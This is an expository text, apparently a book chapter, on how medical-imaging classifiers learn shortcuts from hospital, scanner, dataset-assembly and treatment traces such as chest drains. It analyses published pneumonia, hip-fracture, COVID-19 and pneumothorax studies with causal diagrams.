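Bareinboim and colleagues' definition of recoverability rules out such coincidences. It requires any two populations that fit the diagram and produce the same selected data to also agree on P(y∣x), so a match for one set of numbers does not count. Correcting with a known prevalence does work here, because conditioning on disease blocks every path between opacity and S. The archive therefore gives the correct rates of opacity, 80% among the sick and 20% among the healthy, and combining them with the true prevalence of 50% corrects the 39% to 80%. Prevalence isn't enough for a classifier that also uses the mark. That correction requires knowing how often marked and unmarked patients are sick in the population, which means diagnosing a sample of patients whom the archive did not select.

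## Pneumonia and hip fracture: hospitals and scanners as common causes

The invented outbreak hospital, with its mark on every film, closely resembles a case in real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used 3,807 films from a third, Indiana University's patient network, only for testing. Films were labelled with pneumonia far more often at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

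The researchers scored each network by its AUC (area under the receiver-operating curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
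| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled patients, but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Most of the difference comes from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. Given the test sets' sizes and pneumonia rates, about 74% of the sick–healthy pairs consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. The rule ranks all of these pairs correctly and ties on nearly all the others, and each tie counts as half. To reach 0.931, the network must also have ranked almost all of the pairs in that 74% correctly.

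The patients in the pooled test set were new to the network, so the 0.931 is a genuine score. It should hold as long as both hospitals keep their present patients, equipment and labelling habits. But it is a poor measure of how well the network sorts patients within either hospital, where pooling the data made almost no difference (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH).

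The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana, which Zech and colleagues stress, shows that the pooled test score was a poor forecast of performance there. Pooling didn't necessarily make the network worse, since 0.815 was also the best result of the three networks at Indiana. Even their ranking there is uncertain, because only 39 of Indiana's films showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

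### What the hospital does to the image

A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 96% of Indiana films. The technicians' metal tokens helped, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. *When More is Less* (2023) found that a network could perfectly distinguish some hospitals' chest X-rays using only a central crop of 8×8 pixels.

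The diagram has three arrows:

pneumonia ← hospital → image, and pneumonia → image

"Hospital" here stands for everything that differs between the sites, including who comes for an X-ray and how the machines process it. For a film x from hospital h, the probability of pneumonia is

P(y∣x, h) ∝ P(x∣y, h) P(y∣h).

The first factor is the evidence in the image and the second is the hospital's base rate. If the hospital can be identified from the image, P(y∣x) equals P(y∣x, h), and a network that ignored the base rate would fit the pooled data worse. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Suppose that, at both hospitals, some lung finding is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The correct probability of pneumonia for a patient with the finding is then 72% at Mount Sinai and 6% at NIH.

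To test whether networks exploit this difference, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. They kept the overall pneumonia prevalence at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
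| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is close to an experiment on just the diagram's arrow from hospital to pneumonia. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on pooled patients, whichever hospital had the higher rate. The decline at Indiana is less certain because, with only 39 positive films, the confidence intervals overlap even between the balanced cohort and the worst one. *When More is Less* provides similar evidence from four hospitals and nine diseases. For most of its tasks, the effect of adding a second hospital's data on the worst-served group tended to follow the ratio of the two hospitals' disease rates.

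Training on data from a single hospital does not necessarily remove the confounding. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the inverted films only when they looked through the images by hand.

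### Which changes reweighting can repair

Four different changes at these hospitals would put the domain node in four different places.

| What changes | Domain node points to | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia becomes rarer at one hospital | Disease | Reweight that hospital's cases |
| One hospital sends a larger share of the films | Hospital | None needed if the film identifies the hospital |
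| One hospital buys new scanners | Image | Harmonise the images or collect new ones |
| One hospital changes its labelling rule | Label | Relabel |

The first change is prevalence shift. When the diagram includes a common cause, developers have to calculate the weights that Castro and colleagues recommend separately for each hospital, as P*(y∣h)/P(y∣h). If the pneumonia rate fell from 34.2% to 5% at Mount Sinai and stayed the same at NIH, the odds should fall about tenfold for Mount Sinai films and not at all for NIH films. A single pair of class weights would shift the odds by the same factor at both. Using the balanced cohort amounts to reweighting for an imaginary target in which both hospitals have the same rate. It was the only cohort whose pooled score (0.739) closely predicted its score at Indiana (0.732).

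Reweighting assumes that P(x∣y, h) is constant, but new scanners change it. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the hypothetical example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Its developers notice that the input distribution has changed and try importance weighting, which barely helps because the two hospitals' monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. A hospital that supplied no training data usually brings both problems, and nothing in the training data determines which base rate the network will apply to its unfamiliar films.

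AUC can help to tell these changes apart. Within one hospital, a change in prevalence alone cannot alter AUC, which compares sick patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. The NIH network's drop from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai must therefore have another cause. Most of Mount Sinai's films came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so the films looked different there, and the disease may have too. The Mount Sinai network's larger drop, from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, is partly due to harder films or noisier labels at NIH, since even the network trained there reached only 0.750 on NIH films.

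Labelling is the most awkward of the four. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. An unknown part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore comes from the difference in definition, but reweighting treats the whole gap as a difference in how common pneumonia is.

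### Hip fractures within one health system

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, examined 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their models could identify the scanner from the image with an AUC of 1.00, its manufacturer with 0.98, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79. (*SHORTKIT-ML* cites this work for "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy", but the perfect score was for recognising the scanner.)

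The researchers then predicted fractures from three kinds of information. Predictions from the image alone scored 0.78, and those from five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) scored 0.79. Predictions from hospital-process variables, such as the department, the scanner and the priority of the order, scored 0.89, although these variables contain no information about the hip. Adding the image did not improve that score.

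Badgeley and colleagues tested what the image model relied on by pairing each fracture in the test set with a fracture-free X-ray from a similar patient. The model scored 0.77 with randomly chosen controls and 0.76 with controls of similar age and sex. Matching on all five patient variables lowered the score to 0.67. Also matching on hospital-process variables lowered it to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than chance.

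Matching creates an artificial target population in which fractures are no more common among one scanner's patients than another's. Fractures still affect the image, so the score after matching reflects how well the model uses the appearance of the bone. The drop to 0.52 is strong evidence of shortcut learning. The random controls show that the same model keeps its score as long as the hospital's routines don't change.

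"Confounding" describes only some of these variables. A scanner does not break hips, so the common cause must lie further back:

fracture ← age and falls → department → scanner → image

A fracture can also influence the routine. Someone who cannot stand up after a fall is likely to go to the emergency department and get a priority order:

fracture → symptoms → department and priority → scanner → image

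Along the second path, the fracture affects which scanner is used. Matching blocks both paths, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But the two paths would fail under different conditions. A change in patients' ages disrupts the first, while the second depends on how the hospital triages people and would hold even if the number of fractures changed.

The experiment is also a test of a weak model. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each film to 299×299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the output to ten numbers, from which a simple regression predicted fractures. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. A model that Gale and colleagues had trained in Adelaide scored 0.99 both before and after matching. It was trained on twice as many films and used a separate network to zoom in on the hip joint at much higher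 resolution. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the check was less demanding, but the result suggests that a model relies less on the scanner when it can detect the fracture itself.

### Beer, beans and knees

A model can also be tested on a target that the image should not reveal. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. If a method finds an effect where there cannot be one, something else is producing the association. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling ran such a test on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, their networks could predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

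The study's explanation centres on clues such as the clinical site and the X-ray equipment, which gives a familiar diagram:

diet ← site → image

No arrow runs from diet to image, so the network has no equivalent of lung opacity to find. The researchers tried to remove such clues with only marginal success, because the networks then used others. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

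This is an imperfect negative control. For instance, men's and women's knees differ, and their drinking habits may too, which would connect beer to the image through anatomy at every site. The study shows that a network's ability to predict a trait from the image is not enough to conclude that the knee shows it, but it does not establish that the site accounts for all of the accuracy.

### Site signatures in foundation models

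Zech's and Badgeley's models are dated, and developers today often begin with a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. The network converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers train a small classifier on these embeddings. Any information about the hospital in the embeddings is then available to every classifier trained on them.

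de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small patches of tissue covering five cancers and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

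Virchow2 was the only model that scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the embeddings of another model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer with 83%.

A classifier may not rely on the centre even if the embedding contains information about it, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of classifiers that copy the label of the most similar patches. They included only breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied. If the centre were irrelevant, a fifth of the similar patches that misled the classifier would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch, but with Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

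The centre was not a common cause here, although the paper calls these neighbours "same-center confounders". The researchers had drawn equal numbers of slides of both cancers from every centre, so the centre gave no information about which cancer a patient had. The classifier went wrong because staining and scanning affected the embedding more than the disease did. Reweighting by prevalence can't help, since prevalence did not differ between centres.

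Scanning the same specimen on several machines isolates the scanner's effect even more cleanly. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared five models this way. For four of them, slides grouped by scanner rather than by specimen in a two-dimensional plot. Additional training to reduce the effect of scanner differences made the results more consistent across machines and improved prediction of changes in EGFR, a cancer gene, with every model.

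The problem persists in 2026. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models for robustness on three benchmarks. The rankings were similar (a correlation of about 0.90), so robustness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models agree on which chest X-rays are most alike. Agreement depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings.

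Much of the current work tries to remove the signature through training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends doing this after the original training, using matched acquisitions. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) instead penalise differences between hospitals' embeddings, and report consistent improvements with or without unlabelled images from the new hospital.

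Such penalties can weaken useful features when disease rates differ between hospitals. If a third of one hospital's patients have pneumonia and only 1% of another's do, any feature that detects pneumonia will have a different distribution at each. Forcing the two distributions to match would weaken that feature along with the scanner's signature. Matching the distributions separately for sick and healthy patients avoids this, but requires labels or good guesses at them.

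### Is a common cause an error in prediction?

Confounding biases estimates of causal effects. A classifier is supposed to estimate P(y∣x), which includes the association that runs through the hospital, so a common cause does not by itself bias that estimate.

A scanner that every kind of patient uses equally is not a confounder, but researchers often use the term more loosely. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), for example, refers to adjusting for the "confounding effects" of variations in imaging conditions. Research on hospital text is more exact. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) uses "confounding shift" only for a change between training and testing in how common the label is at a given value of the confounder. This is the change in P(y∣h) that Zech and colleagues engineered.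 *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which calls it "provenance shift", lets researchers produce it artificially in different degrees. Butler and colleagues use the similar term "confounder shift" for a change in how common the confounder itself is, such as a larger share of films from Mount Sinai.

There is a good case for letting a model use a patient's hospital as a predictor. Doctors take base rates into account, and a service that ranked patients from NIH and Mount Sinai in one queue would be right to put most Mount Sinai patients first. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous system can benefit from patient and process variables, whether or not anyone knows it is using them. Butler and colleagues note that unstable relationships may still be useful for prediction, though nobody can verify their value in advance.

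The case against letting a model use the scanner as a cue is strongest when a doctor reads the model's output. Suppose that emergency patients have twice the usual odds of a fracture. If the model doubles the odds because it recognises the emergency department's scanner, and the doctor doubles them again because the patient came through that department, the final odds are twice as high as they should be. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient data as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The difference is small, but AUC measures only how well patients are ranked, and double counting can distort the probabilities more than the ranking.

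Keeping the two kinds of evidence separate meets most of these objections:

odds of disease = [P(x∣sick, h) / P(x∣healthy, h)] × [P(sick∣h) / P(healthy∣h)]

Developers can train the image model on balanced data to estimate the first factor, and each hospital can calculate the second from its own records. If the disease becomes rarer, the hospital changes one number. Doctors can also see which information the estimate already includes. Developers would still need to work on the first factor for a new scanner.

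When a common cause operates everywhere, a network that relies on the resulting association can transport well but still be of little use to doctors. Zech and colleagues point out that a network might learn to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia. Hospitals generally use these machines for patients who are too ill to be moved, so the association could hold at almost any hospital. The network would then transport well, but it would tell doctors little they didn't already know when they ordered the X-ray.

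## COVID-19 X-rays: datasets in which the diagnosis decided the source

The hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied had different pneumonia rates before anyone pooled their X-rays. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers created a much stronger association between source and diagnosis when they assembled their datasets. They had few X-rays of infected patients, so they collected them from journals and websites, and they took X-rays of uninfected patients from large archives that predated the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the two collections predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly.

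They trained networks on two such datasets. They built Dataset I to imitate the data used in several published models. For Dataset II, they took both classes from one Spanish region, expecting fewer shortcuts.

| Dataset | Repository | Origin of the films | COVID-19 films | Other films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID | Journal figures and websites | 312 | 96 |
| I | ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center | 0 | 112,120 |
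| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | Several hospitals in the Valencian region | 1,596 | 0 |
| II | PadChest | One hospital in the same region | 0 | 96,270 |

DeGrave and colleagues' networks had AUCs of 0.992 (Dataset I) and 0.995 (Dataset II) on held-out X-rays from the dataset they were trained on. On the other dataset, their AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, respectively. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks trained on Dataset I lost about half of their advantage over guessing, and those trained on Dataset II lost 60%.

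The internal scores provide almost no evidence of what the networks had learned, because a rule that ranked every GitHub film above every NIH film would score 0.9996 on the whole of Dataset I, and the equivalent rule for Dataset II would score 1.

A network could also lose accuracy on another dataset because the "COVID-19" label means something different there. Journals tend to print films with visible disease, whereas in the Spanish repository a positive laboratory test was enough for the label. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish films, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on these labels scored 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally, so most of the gap remained, and simpler models did not close it either.

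### Which marks the networks used

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. In some X-rays they highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted laterality markers (letters marking the left or right side), arrows from journal figures, the image edges and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make films of uninfected patients resemble those of infected patients, and vice versa. The networks added or removed cloudiness in the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also altered the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered films to the new class, which confirms that the networks had changed features the classifiers used. This result doesn't show which features mattered most, because the lungs and the markers changed together.

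Editing one feature at a time gives clearer evidence. When the researchers swapped the markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative film, but fell only from nearly 100% to 99% for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None changed the output for the positive film as much as the marker swap had, and only four changed the output for the negative film as much. In another film, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the estimated odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, though the probability stayed below 1%. These individual examples show that the network could rely on such features, but not how often it did.

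DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts may work in both datasets and inflate even the external score. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either dataset. The repositories' summary figures suggest that sex could have helped only a little. In both datasets, the share of women was about eight percentage points lower in the COVID-19 repository than in its counterpart, but a classifier that used only sex would score about 0.54.

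The associations of beam direction and age with COVID-19 reversed between the two datasets. Front-to-back films made up 26% of the GitHub collection and 40% of the NIH one, but 58% of the Spanish COVID-19 films and only 5% of PadChest. The GitHub patients were on average ten years older than the NIH patients, while the Spanish COVID-19 patients were four years younger than PadChest's. Either association, if learned from one dataset, would have misled a network on the other. The external scores therefore combine the effects of shortcuts that disappeared, reversed or still worked, so they are a poor measure of how well the networks recognised disease in the lungs.

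### Two diagrams of the watermark

Bellamy and colleagues cite this study for their watermark example, which they draw as a causal chain:

infection → admitting hospital → watermark

They mention that paths containing colliders could also produce shortcut features, but do not draw one. A collider fits these datasets better:

infection → S ← source → watermark

"Source" is the hospital or publication that a film comes from, and S is entry into the dataset. Compilers took films from journals mostly because the patients had COVID-19, and took films from the NIH archive to represent patients without it. The watermark therefore predicts infection among the selected films, even if infection doesn't affect where a patient goes.

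Under both diagrams, a network should do well on held-back films and worse on films from elsewhere, so the external test can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ for new patients at the original hospitals, where the watermark stays informative under the first diagram, as long as admissions follow the same pattern, but not under the second. An infected patient who came to the NIH Clinical Center in 2021 would have had a film with NIH markers, which a network trained on Dataset I would probably have treated as evidence against infection. An unselected series of patients from one of the contributing hospitals would be a good test of which diagram is right.

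The selection diagram isn't a perfect fit either. According to *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning*, the PadChest films used for this purpose date from 2009 to 2017, and the Spanish COVID-19 films come from 11 hospitals between February and April 2020. Nobody had to exclude infected patients from PadChest, because the disease did not yet exist. One could therefore draw the period as a common cause:

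infection ← period → image

This association exists in a population that mixes patients from 2014 with patients from 2020, but no clinic has such a population. If the target population is people X-rayed during the pandemic, PadChest is a sample from a different population, and the diagram needs a domain node as well as S.

The association between COVID-19 and arrows on images taken from journals arose only when someone combined two collections into one dataset. This is the main difference from the pneumonia case, where the hospitals differed whether or not anyone trained a network.

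### Applying the recovery test

Suppose the aim is to compute P(y∣x), the probability of infection given the film, for everyone X-rayed at the contributing hospitals. The recovery theorem requires infection and S to be independent given the film. The diagram has an arrow directly from infection to S, so conditioning on the film cannot make them independent. P(y∣x) is therefore not recoverable from the dataset alone.

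The Spanish repository shows why collecting more films of infected patients from the same hospitals would not help. It has 1,596 such films. The hospitals might have X-rayed 400 uninfected patients in those weeks, or 16,000. Infected patients would account for 80% of the films with these hospitals' markers in the first case and only 9% in the second, but the repository would be identical in both. Additional films of infected patients would describe that group more precisely, but would give no information about how many uninfected patients had films with the same markers.

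Of the repairs that use outside data, finding further variables that separate infection from S cannot work here, because infection affects S directly. The other repair combines a known prevalence with P(x∣y), the appearance of films among infected and uninfected patients. Bareinboim and colleagues show how to reconstruct P(x∣y) with an additional variable, here the source r:

P(x∣y) = Σ_r P(x∣y, r, S = 1) P(r∣y)

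The formula is valid if the film is independent of S given the diagnosis and the source. The simple diagram meets this condition, but a journal's preference for striking films would violate it. Hospital records could provide P(r∣y), the distribution of infected and uninfected patients across the sources.

Even so, the formula can't be used on Dataset II. It requires films of infected patients from PadChest's hospital and of uninfected patients from the COVID-19 hospitals, and the dataset has neither. Bareinboim and colleagues' definition of recoverability assumes that every combination in the available distributions has a positive probability, but two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis are empty in Dataset II. In Dataset I, the 96 other films from GitHub fill one of these gaps, but the dataset still has no infected patients from NIH.

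Other common remedies fail for the same reason. Reweighting each hospital's cases by P*(y∣h)/P(y∣h) would require dividing by zero. DeGrave and colleagues also rule out unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a network to ignore where a film came from. When source and diagnosis coincide, a network that discards all information about the source must also discard all information about the diagnosis.

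The most useful external data would therefore be labelled films for the missing combinations of diagnosis and source, along with records of how common each combination is. Some of these films already exist. *Explainable Machine Learning for COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification With Texture-Based Features Extraction* describes a companion dataset to the Spanish COVID-19 repository, with 5,827 X-ray studies of patients who tested negative. The companion dataset comes from the same regional image bank, so it should be a much better comparison group than PadChest if the hospitals and dates also match.

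The COVIDGR dataset avoids the problem by design. *Assessing clinical applicability* reports that all its films came from the same equipment at one hospital in Granada, and that every patient had a laboratory test within 24 hours of the X-ray. Its curators selected films to balance positive and negative results. If they chose by test result alone, knowing the true prevalence among such patients is enough to correct a model's predicted probabilities. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek likewise recommend that every participating institution collect both positive and negative cases.

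### Does cropping help?

Cropping out the watermarks, as Bellamy and colleagues suggest, removes only some of the source's effects on the film. The patient's position, the scanner and later image processing can leave traces too, so this path stays open:

infection → S ← source → scanner traces → image

Cropping would work if the remaining part of the film contained no trace of the source. The lungs of infected patients would then look the same in the dataset as in the population, as would those of uninfected patients, so knowing the prevalence would be enough to recover P(y∣lungs).

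The pneumonia studies suggest that this rarely happens, since tiny crops were enough to identify the hospital, and other work suggests the same. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them, and still found bias from the choice of database. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) repeated the Name That Dataset test, in which a model must identify the dataset an image belongs to, on widely used chest X-ray collections. It found that bias can exist even in large, carefully curated ones.

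Developers can also break the path at S by including patients with both diagnoses from every source, in the same proportions. This works even for traces that nobody has identified or can see. But balancing the data this way only prevents the source from predicting the diagnosis. A strong source signature can still cause errors, as the tissue-slide models showed.

### The practice in 2025 and 2026

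Most of the early models probably had little effect on patients. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* reviewed 463 papers and judged only 12 mature. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where DeGrave and Janizek worked, several hospitals had deployed the COVID-Net model, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

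Researchers still assemble datasets by label. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* (2025) pooled nine sources, including an Italian collection of confirmed COVID-19 patients and two Chinese archives, one of healthy subjects and one of infected subjects. *Fine-Tuned Segment Anything Model with Low-Rank Adaptation for Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used COVID-19 films from a Saudi hospital taken in 2020 and 2021, normal films from the same hospital taken in 2017 and 2018, and viral pneumonia films from public datasets. Although the COVID-19 and normal films came from one hospital, diagnosis was still linked to when they were taken.

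Age can be an even more obvious clue. Developers have taken normal films from a popular pneumonia collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle. *UMLF-COVID* notes that this collection consists of X-rays of children aged one to five from Guangzhou. A network trained to separate these films from those of adults with COVID-19 could succeed by recognising a small ribcage.

The COVID-19 Radiography Database, also on Kaggle, combines X-rays from several public collections. Chauhan, Edla and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of COVID-19 using edge devices by a light-weight convolutional neural network*, report 98.91% accuracy after training and testing on images from a single dataset. *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* (2025) merged the database with another Kaggle collection.

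Some researchers who know about the problem still use this database. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite DeGrave and colleagues and train classifiers to concentrate on the lungs. Their method improved accuracy and increased the share of attention inside the lungs, but they trained and tested on halves of the same database, so a scanner trace within the lungs could still have helped the classifiers. They also added altered copies to expand the viral pneumonia class from 1,345 films to 5,000 before dividing the data, so versions of the same film could have ended up in both halves.

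The best evidence that a model trained on pooled public data can work elsewhere comes from Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*. They pooled four public sources, including both repositories from Dataset I, excluded children, removed the duplicates they could identify and processed all images identically. Accuracy fell only from 96.8% on public validation data to 93.7% on 320 films from a Kuwaiti hospital and its affiliated health centres. These films covered all three of the model's classes (normal, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia), so a network that had learned only to recognise the public repositories should have done far worse.

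This result suggests that data assembled by diagnosis can produce a useful model, but it does not establish that the model relies on the lungs. The model confused the two diseases in only seven of the 148 Kuwaiti patients with COVID-19 or another viral pneumonia, although Masoomi and colleagues write that chest X-rays alone usually can't identify the virus responsible. They acknowledge that patient selection and uncertain diagnoses may account for some of the apparent difference between the diseases, and that they have not yet tested the model with the borders, markers and areas outside the lungs hidden.

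## Chest drains and ink marks: traces of treatment in the image

A test at a new hospital, like the one in Kuwait, exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut feature loses its link to the disease there. Some links persist across hospitals because doctors in different places treat the same disease in much the same way, and the treatment shows up in the image. The best-studied example is the chest drain. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on later X-rays.

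Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then checked the test set and found a drain on 80% of the pneumothorax films. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore performed worse on the more dangerous cases, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

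Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 90% of the network's positive calls were correct for the group with drains and 60% for the group without. Part of that difference arises because the group with drains is four times as large. If both figures count the same false alarms, a network that detected the same proportion of each group would still score 90% for the group with drains and 69% for the group without.

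The AUCs don't have this problem, but they fit the 80% poorly. If the researchers compared both groups with the same healthy films, the overall AUC must be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by group size. That average is 0.91 if 80% of the pneumothorax films show drains, and 0.87 if about 60% do. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains on 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax films (63%) in a test set from the same collection. Untreated patients may therefore be a larger minority than the 2019 figure suggests.

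### A link that holds in every hospital

The diagram needs no common cause and no selection:

pneumothorax → diagnosis → drain → image, and pneumothorax → image

The drain is an effect of the diagnosis, although Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe it as "not causally linked to pneumothorax diagnosis". A domain node for the hospital would point to the drain only if hospitals differed in how readily they insert one. If they don't, and nothing else differs, P(y∣x) is directly transportable from one hospital to the next. A high score in external validation then correctly measures performance on the new hospital's films, including those that show drains.

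The evidence fits a link of this kind. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez et al., 2022) found that excluding films with drains lowered performance on both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, a Stanford collection. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo et al., 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text, without training them further on the NIH films. Five scored higher on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of precision and recall that adjusts for how rare the disease is. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little accuracy to lose.

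Pedersen and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal signals of one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without. This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on drains. If each figure compares only patients with the same drain status, the drain can't affect the ranking within either group, however much the model relies on it. The drain labels were also doubtful. Software had supplied them for the films without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five films the researchers inspected.

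A chest drain is a legitimate predictor for a model meant to search a hospital's whole archive for pneumothoraces, but it is a shortcut feature for one meant to alert doctors to pneumothoraces they haven't noticed, because none of those patients has had a drain inserted for the condition.

### Two populations without drains

M is 1 for a film with a drain and 0 for a film without one. We can reuse the earlier table of 1,000 invented patients, with the drain in place of the mark. In that table, a classifier that followed M was correct 90% of the time. Restricting use to M = 0 can mean either that a developer selects the archived films that show no drain, or that a hospital runs the model on all 1,000 patients before treating anyone.

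| Target | Sick patients | Found by following the drain | Probability of disease if the film shows opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films in the archive | 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 80% |
| Archive films without a drain | 50 of 500 | 0 | 31% |
| All patients before treatment | 500 of 1,000 | 0 | 80% |

On the archive films without a drain, the classifier calls every patient healthy. It is correct for 90% of them, but it misses every case of disease. On films taken before treatment, it also calls every patient healthy and is correct for only half.

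Choosing films without a drain selects on the image alone, because the drain is part of the image. This leaves P(y∣x) unchanged, so the first of these failures is not, strictly speaking, a failure of transport. A model that had learned P(y∣x) exactly would give a patient without a drain a 31% chance of disease if the film showed an opacity and a 3% chance if it didn't, and its AUC in this group would be 0.80. The classifier in the table fails because it learned nothing about the lung. Real networks presumably learn something about it, so an AUC of 0.77 could mean that the network made too little use of the lung or that these pneumothoraces are harder to see.

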